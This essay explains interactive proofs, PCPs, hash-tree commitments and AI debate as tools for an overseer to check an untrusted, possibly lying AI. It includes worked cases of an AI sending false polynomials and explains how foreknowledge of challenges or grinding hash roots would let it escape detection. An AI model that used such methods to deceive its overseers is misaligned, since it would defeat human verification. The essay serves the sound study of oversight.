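The lists share the label 101, so the true sum is 1, but the AI claims that it is 0. In the first round, only the labels with y = 0 and z = 1 contribute, because B is 0 whenever z = 0, and A is 0 when y and z are both 1. At those labels A and B both equal X, so the correct polynomial is X². Sending it would expose the lie, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. The AI instead sends X² − X, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 0. Suppose the overseer's random numbers are 3, 2 and 4.

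| Round | Honest polynomial | AI's polynomial | Random number | Honest value | AI's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X² | X² − X | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 15X² − 24X + 9 | 15X² − 27X + 9 | 2 | 21 | 15 |
| 3 | 35X² − 14X | 35X² − 20X | 4 | 504 | 480 |

After the first round, the AI has to defend the value 6, although the correct value is 9. In round 2, its polynomial gives 9 at 0 and −3 at 1, which add up to 6 as required, and in round 3 the values 0 and 15 add up to 15. Every check so far has passed. Then Alice computes A(3, 2, 4) = −18 and Bob computes B(3, 2, 4) = −28. The product is 504, but the AI's polynomial gives 480, so they reject.

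The AI could have escaped detection only if a random number had been a point where its polynomial agreed with the honest one. It could then have answered honestly from there on. In this example, the two polynomials in each round agree only at 0, and two different polynomials of degree 2 can never agree at more than two points.

For the same reason, each random number has to come after the polynomial it tests. If the AI had known in advance that r₁ was 3, it could have sent 4X² − 10X + 3 in the first round. This polynomial's values at 0 and 1 are 3 and −3, which sum to 0, as the false claim requires. Its value at 3 is 9, the same as the honest polynomial's. The AI could then have answered the remaining rounds truthfully and passed the final test.

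Only the final test involves the data. The earlier checks compare the AI's statements with each other, and the AI can always keep those consistent. So Alice and Bob still have to go through their lists, but they only have to evaluate each list at one point.

For the million-bit case, the AI sends 20 polynomials with three coefficients each, the overseer sends 20 random numbers and Bob sends one value. If every message goes to everyone and counts once, that makes 81 numbers of 31 bits, or 2,511 bits, of which the AI sends 1,860. The probability that a lie goes undetected is at most 40/p, or less than one in 50 million. Compared with the square grid, the conversation cuts communication by a factor of 38 and is less likely to miss a lie.

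A single overseer with little memory saves even more. Before the data arrive, he picks all 20 random numbers, which make up a secret point. He keeps a running value of A and of B at that point as the data come in, and reveals each number only when its round comes. This takes less than 1,000 bits of memory. Chakrabarti and colleagues credit Cormode, Thaler and Yi with showing that conversations about streams can require exponentially less memory and communication than written annotations. The secret point works only once, because the AI knows nearly all of it by the end of the conversation. To check another claim about the same data, the overseer needs either another point that he stored from the start or another pass over the data.

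### From adding up a list to checking a computation

In the sum-check protocol, a logical formula can replace the data, because the overseer only needs to be able to evaluate it at one random point. "And" becomes multiplication, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and the sum over all settings of the variables is the number of settings that make the formula true. A formula with 100 variables has 2^100 settings, but to check this count the overseer needs only about 100 rounds and one evaluation of the formula.

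Shamir extended the method to statements of the form "there is a move such that for every reply there is a move …", which describe perfect play in a board game. "For every x" becomes the product of the values at x = 0 and x = 1, and "there is an x" has a similar translation. Products would double the degree at every step, so the protocol includes extra rounds that reduce it again, for instance by replacing x² with x, which makes no difference at 0 and 1. This lets an overseer limited to polynomial time check any answer in PSPACE. He can't go further, because an algorithm with polynomial memory can work through every possible conversation, one after another, and calculate how well the best prover would do. The class of questions that have interactive proofs is called IP, so the theorem is written IP = PSPACE. One AI that answers random questions can therefore prove everything that Irving and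 colleagues' two debaters can.

Fortnow points out in *Open No More* (2026) that the proof of IP = PSPACE does not relativize, which means it can fail if the parties may consult an arbitrary black box. The overseer needs a formula he can evaluate at points such as (3, 2, 4), and we don't have one for human judgement.

The theorem also puts no limit on the AI's work. To write down the first polynomial for a formula with 100 variables, an honest AI may have to add up 2^100 terms, and no physical computer could do that. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum solved this problem for computations that somebody has carried out. In their protocol, the AI's work is polynomial in the size of the computation, and the overseer's work can be much smaller than the computation.

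They write the computation as a circuit with layers of gates, each of which adds or multiplies two values from the layer below. The AI first states the output. Each gate's value can be written as a sum over all pairs of gates in the layer below, in which only the pair wired to that gate contributes. One run of sum-check therefore turns a claim about one layer into two claims about the polynomial that encodes the layer below, each giving its value at a random point. A further exchange merges the two claims into one, and the process repeats one layer down. When it reaches the input, the overseer checks the last claim by evaluating the polynomial that encodes the input at one point, as Alice and Bob did with their lists.

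A circuit with 100 layers of 2^20 gates has about 100 million gates. Each layer takes 40 rounds of sum-check, because the label for a pair of gates has 40 bits, and one more round to merge the two claims. This takes 5,642 bits per layer and about 560,000 for the whole computation, with an error probability below 1 in 200,000. The overseer must also evaluate a polynomial that describes the wiring, which is easy when the wiring follows a regular pattern but can otherwise take as long as redoing the computation. According to Chakrabarti and colleagues, the protocol works for an overseer who sees the input only once. Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler built a version that "approaches practicality".

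### How far the number of rounds can fall

That example needs more than 4,000 rounds, and each round can start only after the previous one ends. A written proof is much more convenient. Thaler notes that the prover can send it as a single email attachment or post it on a website. It can also be reused in ways that a conversation can't.

In the intermediate protocols, Alice and Bob arrange their million bits in a cube with several dimensions, run sum-check on all dimensions but one, and let Bob send his values along the remaining one. With a single round, this is the grid protocol. The bottom row of the table is the full sum-check over 20 variables.

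| Messages from the AI | Arrangement of the bits | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 × 1,024 | 95,232 |
| 2 | 3 dimensions of 102 (slightly padded) | 15,810 |
| 3 | 4 dimensions of 32 | 6,944 |
| 4 | 5 dimensions of 16 | 4,464 |
| 20 | 20 dimensions of 2 | 2,511 |

Most of the saving comes from the first few questions. The full sum-check can run in only ten rounds if each address is labeled with ten digits from 0 to 3 instead of 20 bits. The AI's polynomials then have seven coefficients instead of three, but the total is still exactly 2,511 bits.

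With any fixed number of messages, however, the number of bits these protocols need grows as a power of n: about √n for one message, the cube root of n for two and the fourth root for three. With log n rounds, it grows only slightly faster than log n. Klauck's theorem proves that any one-message protocol needs at least on the order of √n bits, although this bound is weak for lists of a million bits, where √n is only 1,024. For lists of 2^60 bits, a 60-round conversation with 61-bit numbers takes 14,701 bits, while any written proof and its check take on the order of a billion.

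Klauck's lower bound for disjointness covers only proofs that the AI writes before it sees any random bits. It does not apply if the overseer first asks a random question and the AI replies once. Klauck thought it unlikely that such a protocol could solve disjointness with few bits of communication, but he could not rule it out.

For an overseer who has all the data but lacks computing power, the evidence is indirect. Babai and Moran proved that any constant number of rounds can be reduced to one random question and one answer, though the messages get longer. They also showed that if the number of rounds grows with the input, it can be halved. If every question in PSPACE had an interactive proof with, say, ten rounds, a single question and answer would be enough for all of them. That would turn a board game with any number of moves into a puzzle of the form "for every first move there is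 a reply", with a quick check of who has won. Most complexity theorists think this is impossible, but nobody has proved it. This argument does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which AI has refuted.

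## How few bits can a single AI send and still be checked?

When both sides can see the whole question and the overseer lacks only the computing power to answer it, one bit from the AI is sometimes enough. Suppose the AI reports that two anonymised networks of accounts are different, meaning that no renaming of the accounts turns one into the other (graph non-isomorphism). A single renaming would disprove this claim if it were false, but there may be no short proof of it if it is true. Goldreich and Håstad (1997) noted in *On the Complexity of Interactive Proof with Bounded Communication* that nobody had shown the problem to be in NP.

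Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson found a way to check the claim by conversation:

1. The overseer secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two networks.
2. He renames its accounts at random and sends the result to the AI.
3. The AI replies with one bit, naming the network it thinks he chose.
4. He accepts if the AI is right.

If the networks differ, an AI with enough computing power can always tell which one the scrambled copy came from. If they are the same, the copy is equally likely to have come from either, so the AI has to guess and is wrong half the time. If the overseer sends twenty copies at once, each made with fresh coin tosses, the AI replies with 20 bits, and a false claim passes with probability below one in a million.

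For example, four accounts can be linked in a chain, where they form a line, or in a star, where one account is linked to the other three. There are 12 ways to name the accounts in a chain and 4 in a star. No arrangement is in both lists, so if one network is a chain and the other is a star, the AI can always tell which one the overseer chose. But if both are chains, the overseer sends each of the same 12 arrangements with probability 1/12, whichever network he chose.

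The trick also works for some questions about numbers. Suppose the AI claims that 2 is not a square modulo 15, which means that no square leaves the remainder 2 when divided by 15. The overseer picks a random r that has no factor in common with 15 and sends the remainder of either r² or 2r². The remainder of r² is always 1 or 4, and that of 2r² is always 2 or 8, so the AI can tell which one was sent. If the claim had been about 4, which is a square, r² and 4r² would each leave 1 or 4 with equal probability, so the AI could only guess. *On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover* (Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson, 2002) lists this among the problems that have one-bit proofs but, most experts believe, no efficient algorithm.

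### Why the coins must stay secret

In the sum-check protocol, the overseer can announce each random number as soon as the AI has sent the polynomial that the number tests. But in the graph game, an AI that saw the coin toss before replying would name the right network every time, whether or not the networks differ.

No other one-bit protocol with public coins avoids this. Suppose the overseer sends a random string r, the AI replies with one bit, and the overseer decides from r and that bit. Then he doesn't need the AI, because for any r he can try both replies himself and see whether either would make him accept. The share of strings for which one of them does is exactly the best AI's chance of success, and he can estimate it from a few hundred samples. In the graph game, one of the two replies always works, even for a false claim, but an AI making a false claim doesn't know which one.

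Goldwasser and Sipser showed how to convert any interactive proof into one with public coins, but Goldreich and colleagues stress that the conversion can increase the number of bits the prover sends.

### How much certainty a bit can buy

Twenty bits reduced the error to one in a million, and no protocol can do much better with 20 bits unless the overseer could have settled the question without the AI. He could replace the AI's replies with coin tosses. If the claim is true, the tosses match the honest replies with probability at least 2^-20, so true claims pass at least that often. If false claims passed noticeably less often, he could tell the two cases apart by running the check several million times with random replies. So b bits from the AI can reduce the error to about 2^-b but no further, except on questions that the overseer can settle himself with on the order of 2^b runs.

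Goldreich and colleagues showed that, under some conditions on the error probabilities, an overseer can check an AI that sends a single bit on exactly the questions with statistical zero-knowledge proofs. In these proofs, the overseer learns practically nothing except that the claim is true. In the graph game, for instance, he already knows which bit an honest AI will send. All these questions reduce to a general form of the game, in which the overseer draws a sample from one of two random processes and the AI names the process. The best AI succeeds with probability (1 + d)/2, where d is the statistical distance between the processes, which ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never produce the same sample.

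### Working through every conversation

In the graph game, only the AI's message is short. For a network of 100 accounts, the overseer must send 4,950 bits, one for each pair of accounts that could be linked. Goldreich and Håstad proved that if the total number of bits sent in both directions is small, the overseer can do without the AI. If c bits in total are enough to check the answer to a question, a randomized algorithm can find the answer in time 2^O(c) multiplied by a polynomial in the length of the question.

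The algorithm calculates how well the best possible AI would do:

1. List every partial conversation. There are fewer than 2^(c+1).
2. For each complete conversation, work out the probability that the overseer accepts, given that his coin tosses led there.
3. Work backwards from the end. Where it is the AI's turn, take the highest value among its possible messages. Where it is the overseer's turn, take the average, weighting each message by the probability that he sends it.
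4. The value at the start is the best AI's chance of success. By completeness and soundness, it is high if the claim is true and low if it is false.

Four accounts have six possible links, so the graph game takes 7 bits, six for the message and one for the reply. If the networks are a chain and a star, every message has a reply that always wins, so the value at the start is 1. If both are chains, each reply wins half the time, so the value is ½.

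Steps 2 and 3 use probabilities that depend on the overseer's private coins, and there may be too many coin sequences to go through. The algorithm therefore draws a random sample of sequences once and calculates as if the overseer chose only among those. A sample of order c · 2^c is enough. For c = 10, the AI has at most 2^10,240 possible strategies. With 356,000 sequences, the chance of misjudging a given strategy's success rate by more than 0.1 is below one in a billion even after multiplying by 2^10,240 to cover every strategy. The proof of Newman's theorem uses the same kind of argument, with pairs of inputs in place of strategies.

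Each bit exchanged can therefore reduce the overseer's computing time by at most a constant factor. For a ten-bit conversation, the algorithm has to simulate the overseer's procedure about 400 million times, which is feasible on a computer. For 100 bits, it would have to run more than 2^200 simulations.

### When only the AI's bits count

If the overseer's coin flips are public, limiting only the AI's bits has nearly the same effect as limiting both sides' bits. When the AI sends c bits, the overseer can decide without the AI's help in time 2^O(c log c), however long his own messages are. Goldreich and Håstad's algorithm samples only about c⁴ of the overseer's possible messages at each of his turns, since a sample gives a good estimate of an average. It still has to try every possible reply from the AI, because a sample could miss the best one.

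Sampling becomes hard with private coins because, to continue a half-finished conversation correctly, the algorithm has to find coin sequences that could have produced it. In the graph game, that means finding a renaming that turns one of the two networks into the scrambled copy, which is the kind of problem the overseer couldn't solve alone. Goldreich and Håstad could bound the running time only for an algorithm with an NP oracle, a hypothetical device that answers any NP question in one step.

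Such a bound implies nothing about NP-complete problems, the hardest problems in NP, because the oracle solves them. The standard example is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula lists conditions on n yes-or-no variables, each of the form "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the problem is to decide whether some setting of the variables meets them all. An efficient algorithm for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP. The AI can prove that a formula is satisfiable by sending a solution, which takes n bits. Would ten bits be enough if the overseer kept his coin flips secret?

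Goldreich and colleagues gave strong evidence that it could not. Their argument is simplest for protocols that never reject a true claim. It uses a game between the AI and a hostile overseer, who chooses his messages freely instead of tossing coins. At the end, he must produce coin tosses that would have led an honest overseer to send the same messages. He wins if an honest overseer with those coins would reject.

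The honest AI always wins if the claim is true, but no strategy for the AI wins every time if the claim is false. In a finite game without chance or hidden information, one player always has a winning strategy, so when the claim is false, the hostile overseer has one. That strategy can be written as a table that gives the overseer's next message after every sequence of bits the AI might have sent so far. If the AI sends b bits in total, the table has fewer than 2^(b+1) entries. Anyone can check it by trying all 2^b sequences, so the table is a written proof that the claim is false.

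For the graph game, the table's three entries are a scrambled network, a renaming that produces it from network 1, and a renaming that produces it from network 2. The hostile overseer reveals the first renaming if the AI says "network 2" and the second if the AI says "network 1". Together, the two renamings prove that the networks are the same.

If ten bits from the AI were enough to prove a formula satisfiable, and the overseer never rejected a true claim, then every unsatisfiable formula would have a table of 2,047 entries that proved it unsatisfiable. Under the same condition, if O(log n) bits were enough for even one NP-complete problem, NP would equal coNP.

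When a protocol sometimes rejects true claims, one losing conversation proves nothing. Someone who wants to prove the claim false must show that at least two thirds of the overseer's coin sequences end in rejection, whatever the AI replies. If the claim were true, an optimal AI could keep that share to at most a third. Goldreich and colleagues designed an interactive proof for this task:

- It follows all of the AI's possible replies, which multiplies the work by up to 2^b.
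- At each of the overseer's turns, the prover sorts his possible messages into groups by how many rejecting coin sequences they leave open. The prover states the size of every group, and the overseer checks random members.
- In a conversation of m messages, the groups have to be so fine that sizes within a group differ by a factor of only about 1 + 1/m. Otherwise the errors could build up and close the gap between one third and two thirds.

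If an NP-complete problem had a proof of this kind with O(log n) bits from the AI and a fixed number of rounds, then every "no" answer to an NP question would have a short interactive proof with a fixed number of rounds. This would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes built from statements such as "for every x there is a y such that for every z …". Any such statement with a fixed number of alternating "for every" and "there is" phrases could then be rewritten with only two. Most complexity theorists consider this collapse very unlikely.

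| Limit on the conversation | What a protocol would give | Excluded for NP-complete problems | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| c bits in total | Randomized algorithm, time 2^O(c) | Polylogarithmic c | NP has no quasi-polynomial algorithm |
| c bits from the AI, public coins | Randomized algorithm, time 2^O(c log c) | Polylogarithmic c | NP has no quasi-polynomial algorithm |
| b bits from the AI, private coins, no error on true claims | Written proofs of "no" answers, length about 2^b | b = O(log n) | NP ≠ coNP |
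| b bits from the AI, private coins, some error on true claims | Interactive proofs of "no" answers, cost about 2^b | b = O(log n) with a fixed number of rounds | The polynomial hierarchy does not collapse |

Quasi-polynomial time means time 2^((log n)^k) for some constant k. The assumption in the first two rows also covers randomized algorithms. If a polylogarithmic number of bits from the AI were enough with private coins, a quasi-polynomial version of the hierarchy's collapse would follow.

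### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

These results leave a wide gap between polylogarithmic communication and the n bits of a full solution. For 3-SAT, theorists could close this gap with the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999. Under ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(δn) steps for some constant δ > 0. ETH, extended to randomized algorithms and combined with the bound on total communication, implied that checking satisfiability takes on the order of n bits, so sending the solution would have been optimal up to a constant factor.

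ETH is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26, 2026, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later. (Here o(n) means anything that grows more slowly than n.) An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm in Anthropic's paper without human input. Both companies have computer-checked proofs in Lean. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Mazor and Pass also had an 18-page elementary proof by late November.

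The linear bound for 3-SAT has therefore lost its justification, but there is still no known shorter proof of satisfiability, because a faster algorithm doesn't by itself shorten the conversation. The speedup is also very small. Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the exponent of OpenAI's algorithm as O(n log log n/√log n). Ignoring the constant factor, that is 0.97n for a million variables and still 0.66n for 2^100. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every setting of the variables on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) concludes that algorithms of Anthropic's type cannot speed up general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables.

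A slightly weaker hypothesis gives nearly the same bound. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose relying on Stearns and Hunt's 1990 Satisfiability Hypothesis. They show that it is equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because their exponent eventually exceeds n^c for every constant c < 1. If the hypothesis also holds for randomized algorithms, the number of bits needed to check satisfiability cannot grow as slowly as n^0.99.

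The refutation applies to some other NP problems but not to many others. According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), it extends to finding a large set of accounts with no links between them. It does not obviously extend to problems where the solution has to be connected, because the natural way to express connectedness in a formula takes on the order of n log n variables, which cancels the saving. Fortnow adds that it gives nothing new for Subset Sum, the question of whether some of n given numbers add up to a target. The best algorithms still take roughly 2^(n/2) steps. If a conversation of o(n) bits could check a Subset Sum claim, Goldreich and Håstad's method would turn it into an algorithm far faster than any now known.

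The case against polylogarithmic communication is as strong as before. It fails only if every NP problem has a quasi-polynomial algorithm, whose running time has an exponent like (log n)². For a million variables, that exponent is about 400, while the new algorithm's is about a million. Even subexponential algorithms for every NP problem, a weaker goal, are still far off. Fortnow explains that they would require the exponent for 3-SAT to grow more slowly than any fixed power of n.

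### A long proof that the overseer barely reads

These limits concern the bits that the parties send, but an overseer can read far fewer. A probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) is a written proof with so much redundancy that the overseer can check it by reading a few bits at random positions.

A simple version for 3-SAT uses parities, like the shared-coin test for equality. With some extra variables, the overseer can rewrite the formula as a list of equations modulo 2 in which no term multiplies more than two variables. The AI writes down two tables. The first gives, for every subset of the variables, the parity of the solution's bits in that subset. The second does the same for every set of pairs of variables, using the products of the two bits in each pair. The overseer then runs four tests:

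1. He picks two random subsets in the first table. Their parities must add up, modulo 2, to the entry for the variables that are in exactly one of the two subsets. This takes 3 bits.
2. He does the same in the second table, for another 3 bits.
3. He picks two random subsets, S and T, in the first table. The product of their parities must equal the second table's entry for all pairs with one variable from S and one from T. This takes 4 bits.
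4. He includes each equation with probability one half and adds up the ones he has included. The sum must hold according to the two tables. If the solution violates even one equation, the sum fails half the time. This takes 4 bits.

The last two tests involve entries whose positions the AI might guess. The overseer computes each of these entries as the sum of two random entries, so the AI gains little by planting false values where he is likely to look. If the formula has no solution, the overseer detects this from the 14 bits with probability at least 5 per cent, whatever the tables contain. After 270 repetitions, the chance that he misses it is below one in a million, and he has read 3,780 bits, regardless of the size of the formula.

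The tables are very long, at 2^n and 2^(n²) bits. In the 1990s, Arora, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy, building on work by Arora and Safra, proved that every NP problem has polynomial-length PCPs that the overseer can check by reading only a constant number of bits.

The AI has to fix the proof before it learns which positions the overseer will read, as with the verdicts on the company's entries. But sending the whole proof takes more bits than sending the solution, so a PCP by itself increases communication even though the overseer reads less.

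### Committing to the proof with a hash tree

Kilian (1992) found a way to fix a long proof without sending it, using a hash function. Such a function turns data of any length into a short string, here 256 bits. The protocol works as follows:

1. The overseer picks a hash function from a suitable family and sends its description.
2. The AI writes a PCP and cuts it into blocks. It hashes the blocks in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains, the root of the tree. It sends only the root.
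3. The overseer sends the random coins that determine which positions he will read.
4. The AI sends the blocks that contain those positions, along with the neighbouring hashes on the path from each block to the root.
5. The overseer recomputes the root from each block. If it always matches, he runs the PCP's tests on the bits he has received.

A proof of 2^40 bits, about a trillion, has 2^32 blocks of 256 bits. To open one block, the AI sends the block and 32 hashes of the same length, or 8,448 bits in all. Opening a hundred blocks takes about 845,000 bits. A proof a thousand times as long would need only ten more hashes per block. Goldreich and Håstad summarise Kilian's result as showing that, for every problem in NP, both the communication and the number of random bits the overseer uses are polylogarithmic.

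To change a block after sending the root, the AI would need to find a collision, which is two different inputs with the same hash. Collisions must exist, because there are more 512-bit inputs than 256-bit hashes, but finding one by brute force takes about 2^128 attempts. The protocol is therefore sound only against provers with limited computing power, which makes it an argument system.

That restriction is why the lower bounds don't apply. Goldreich and Håstad's algorithm calculates the success rate of the best conceivable AI, which could find collisions and get false claims accepted. Its success rate at the start of the conversation can therefore be high for both true and false claims, so it doesn't help the overseer decide whether a claim is true.

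Kilian's theorem assumes that there are hash functions whose collisions even subexponential-size circuits cannot find. If finding a collision among k-bit hashes takes at least 2^(k^δ) steps for some constant δ > 0, then no polynomial-time AI can find collisions among hashes of some polylogarithmic length. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP. It implies P ≠ NP because collisions are easy to check, so they would also be easy to find if P equalled NP. The new 3-SAT algorithms do not refute the assumption, because they don't lower the exponent by a fixed power.

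Many deployed systems use the hash function to choose the positions, so that the AI can send everything in one message. A cheating AI can then privately try one root after another until it gets favorable positions. Guan and colleagues say this is why Flock, a recent system of this type, aims for 128 bits of security by default. They consider 40 bits enough when the overseer watches every attempt.

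Relying on cryptography is riskier when the prover is an AI that may be better than people at finding attacks. Guan and colleagues cite the refutations of ETH and a subexponential algorithm, built on them, for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. The algorithm doesn't break Kilian's protocol, because hash trees don't use elliptic curves. But Guan and colleagues doubt that oversight should depend on unproved cryptographic assumptions at all, and they restore the AI to an earlier saved state before each question instead of having it commit to its proof with hashes.

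## How many bits must a judge read when two AIs argue?

Random checks of a probabilistically checkable proof work only because the proof is so redundant. The overseer doesn't need that redundancy if a second AI has studied the same material and wins by exposing a lie, because the second AI can tell him where to look. Debate turns this into a game between two players, with the overseer as judge. The players are usually called Alice and Bob, and here they are AIs rather than members of the overseer's staff.

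### The game and its reach

In the version Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, both AIs see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names one AI the winner and the other the loser. Each AI replies only to the point in dispute, so the debate follows a single path through a tree of possible arguments that may be far too large for anyone to read.

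Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes below 100, when there are really 25. She has to state how many are below 50 and how many are not. The true figures are 15 and 10, so if hers add up to 26, at least one is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, Alice splits that range in two, and they repeat this until a single number is left, which takes at most seven splits. That number might be 95, which Alice has to count as prime. The judge only needs to notice that 95 is 5 × 19. To check a count of the primes among all numbers of up to 60 bits, 60 splits are enough.

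The same halving trick shows that polynomially long debates before a polynomial-time judge can settle every question in PSPACE. Take an algorithm that uses s bits of memory. The memory can be in at most 2^s states, so the algorithm stops within 2^s steps or runs forever. Alice says what the memory contains halfway through the run, Bob says which half is wrong, and they repeat this on that half. After s rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. With 1,000 bits of memory, the run may take 2^1000 steps, but the debate takes 1,000 rounds and about a million bits.

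Debates of polynomial length, like conversations with a single AI, can't decide problems outside PSPACE, because polynomial memory is enough to work through every possible exchange. If the number of turns is fixed, debate reaches only one level of the polynomial hierarchy.

Bob reduces how much the judge has to read, but he doesn't let the judge settle more questions, since a single AI is already enough for every question in PSPACE.

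### Cross-examination

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how many bits the judge must read with debate query complexity, or DQC. The judge and both AIs know a yes-or-no function f, whose input x has n bits. One AI argues that f(x) = 0 and the other that f(x) = 1. They take turns writing single bits for a number of rounds fixed in advance. The judge then reads ℓ bits from the transcript or x, choosing each based on the bits already read and using no randomness. The rules are valid if, for every x, the AI with the true answer can win whatever the other writes. DQC(f) is the smallest ℓ for which valid rules exist, regardless of the transcript's length.

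For a function that has a circuit of s gates with two inputs each, the following rules are valid:

1. Alice, who argues for 0, writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob writes the number of one gate, which takes log s bits.
3. The judge reads that number and then three values: the one Alice gave for the gate, and the gate's two inputs.
4. Bob wins if the gate's value does not follow from its inputs, or if it is the output gate and Alice gave it the value 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

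The judge reads log s + 3 bits. If the answer is 0, Alice can write the true values and no accusation will succeed. If the answer is 1 but Alice gives the output gate a 0, Bob can check the gates from the inputs upwards and accuse the first one with a false value. That gate's inputs are correct, so its value can't follow from them.

Take the parity of the four bits 1, 0, 1, 1. Gate A adds the first two bits modulo 2, gate B adds the last two, and gate C adds the results. The correct values are A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1. Alice has to write C = 0 to have any chance, which leaves her four options:

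| A | B | C | Where Bob can point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | C, because 1 and 0 give 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | A, because 1 and 0 give 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | B, because 1 and 1 give 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | A, B or C |

The judge reads a two-bit pointer and three one-bit values, for a total of five bits, one more than if he had read the record. With eight input bits and seven gates, he reads six bits, and the advantage grows quickly as the input gets longer. Computing the parity of 2^20 bits takes 2^20 − 1 gates, so the pointer has 20 bits and the judge reads 23 bits in total. The transcript is 1,048,595 bits long, and he reads almost none of it.

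### Shorter transcripts and shallow circuits

Alice has to write so much only because she writes everything before Bob replies. If they take turns, they can use the halving trick. In each of 20 rounds, Alice gives the parities of both halves of the disputed block and Bob picks a half. At the end, Bob says whether he disputes the last remaining bit or a round in which the parities of the two halves did not add up to the parity Alice had given for the whole. If he disputes the bit, the judge reads this choice, Bob's 20 picks, the value Alice gave for that bit and the bit itself in the record, 23 bits again. If he disputes a round, the judge reads only ten bits. Taking turns shrinks the transcript from a million bits to 66.

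Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a bound based on a circuit's depth, the length of its longest path from an input to the output. They adapt a game by Karchmer and Wigderson about a function f. One player holds an input where f is 0, the other an input where f is 1, and they talk until they agree on a position where the inputs differ. The number of bits they need is exactly the depth of the shallowest circuit for f built from AND and OR gates, with negations only at the inputs.

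In the debate, the AIs walk down such a circuit from the output. At an AND gate, the AI arguing for 0 points to an input it claims is 0. At an OR gate, the AI arguing for 1 points to an input it claims is 1. The path ends at a bit of the record, and that bit decides the debate. The judge reads the path and that bit, so DQC is at most the circuit's depth plus one.

For parity, the judge reads more bits in the walk than in cross-examination. A circuit of AND and OR gates that computes the parity of 2^20 bits needs depth 40, so the judge reads 41 bits, one more than the length of the transcript. The gap is wider for deep circuits. With a thousand inputs, a million gates and a depth of 1,000, the judge reads 1,001 bits in the walk and 23 in cross-examination. But for a balanced tree of alternating AND and OR gates over 2^20 bits, the judge reads only 21 bits in the walk, and no debate can require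 fewer.

### Why the judge cannot read less than log n bits

A judge's reading plan is a tree. He starts with one bit, and its value determines which of two bits he reads next. The values of both bits determine which of four he reads third, and so on. A plan for ℓ reads contains at most 2^ℓ − 1 different bit positions.

Suppose two records differ in only one bit and have different answers, but that bit is not in the plan. The judge then reacts to every transcript in the same way for both records, so whichever AI can force a win on one can also force a win on the other, and one of the two verdicts is wrong. If f depends on all n input bits, the plan must therefore contain all of them, which requires ℓ to be greater than log n. For 2^20 bits, that means at least 21 reads. The balanced tree needs exactly 21, and parity needs between 21 and 23.

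Randomness saves a judge little reading in a debate, although it cuts the equality test from a million bits to a few dozen. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a judge who may err a third of the time must still read at least log n − 3 bits. For each position, they take two records that differ only there and have different answers. One AI plays as it honestly would on the first record, and the other plays as it honestly would on the second. The resulting transcript is a legitimate debate about either record, so the judge can tell them apart only by reading the bit at that position. If he reads fewer than log n − 3 bits, his plan includes fewer than n/8 positions across all its branches. For at least seven eighths of the positions, he therefore gives both records the same verdict and is wrong about one. His average error rate over all the pairs is at least 7/16, and choosing randomly among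 such plans can't bring it below that. On the parity of 2^20 bits, randomness could save at most six of the 23 reads.

This is consistent with probabilistically checkable proofs, which an overseer can check with a constant number of reads, because that number covers only reads of the proof. The overseer also reads the whole formula, which isn't counted, while DQC counts every bit of the input that the judge reads. Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor proved in the 1990s that a constant number of reads is enough for debates too, on every question in PSPACE, if the judge tosses coins and his reads of the input aren't counted. When they are counted, coins still let him choose a random place without reading anything, but that doesn't help if a single bit decides the answer. He has to be pointed to that bit, and a pointer to one of n places has log n bits.

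### Everything a debate can decide

The main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues is that the functions with DQC of O(log n) are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class contains the functions that an algorithm can compute with polynomial memory and a polynomial amount of advice, which may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself.

Applying cross-examination to the judge shows that every question in this class needs only O(log n) reads. A PSPACE question has a polynomially long debate, and the judge's procedure for deciding it can be written as a circuit of m gates. After the debate, Alice writes down the value of every gate in that circuit, and Bob points to one. The judge checks only that gate, which takes log m + 3 reads. Repeating this with the new judge doesn't reduce the number of reads further, because a procedure with ℓ reads can need a circuit of about 2^ℓ gates.

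For the converse, suppose the judge reads a·log n bits for some constant a. His plan for what to read contains at most n^a places, so a table of polynomial size can describe it completely. The AIs can also skip any round that the plan never touches, because the honest one can imagine some reply from its opponent and continue from there. This leaves a debate of polynomial length, which a polynomial-time judge can decide with the table as advice. The advice is necessary because DQC allows unrelated rules for different input lengths. For example, if the answer depends only on the record's length, the judge reads no bits, even when no algorithm could compute the answer.

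Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit input needs "only around 20 queries" however complex the problem is. The theorem does not support that figure, because its big-O notation hides the exponent in the size of the judge's procedure. If n is the input length, here one million, the judge reads 23 bits when his procedure has about n gates, 43 when it has n² and 63 when it has n³, all far fewer than a million.

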